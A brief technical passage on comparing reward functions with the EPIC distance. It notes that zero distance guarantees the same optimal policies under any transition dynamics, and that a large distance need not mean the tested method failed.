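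If the new environment is unknown, EPIC is the more cautious choice, because two rewards at distance zero have the same optimal policies under any transition probabilities. But a large EPIC distance does not necessarily mean that the method being tested failed, since g alone can produce it.
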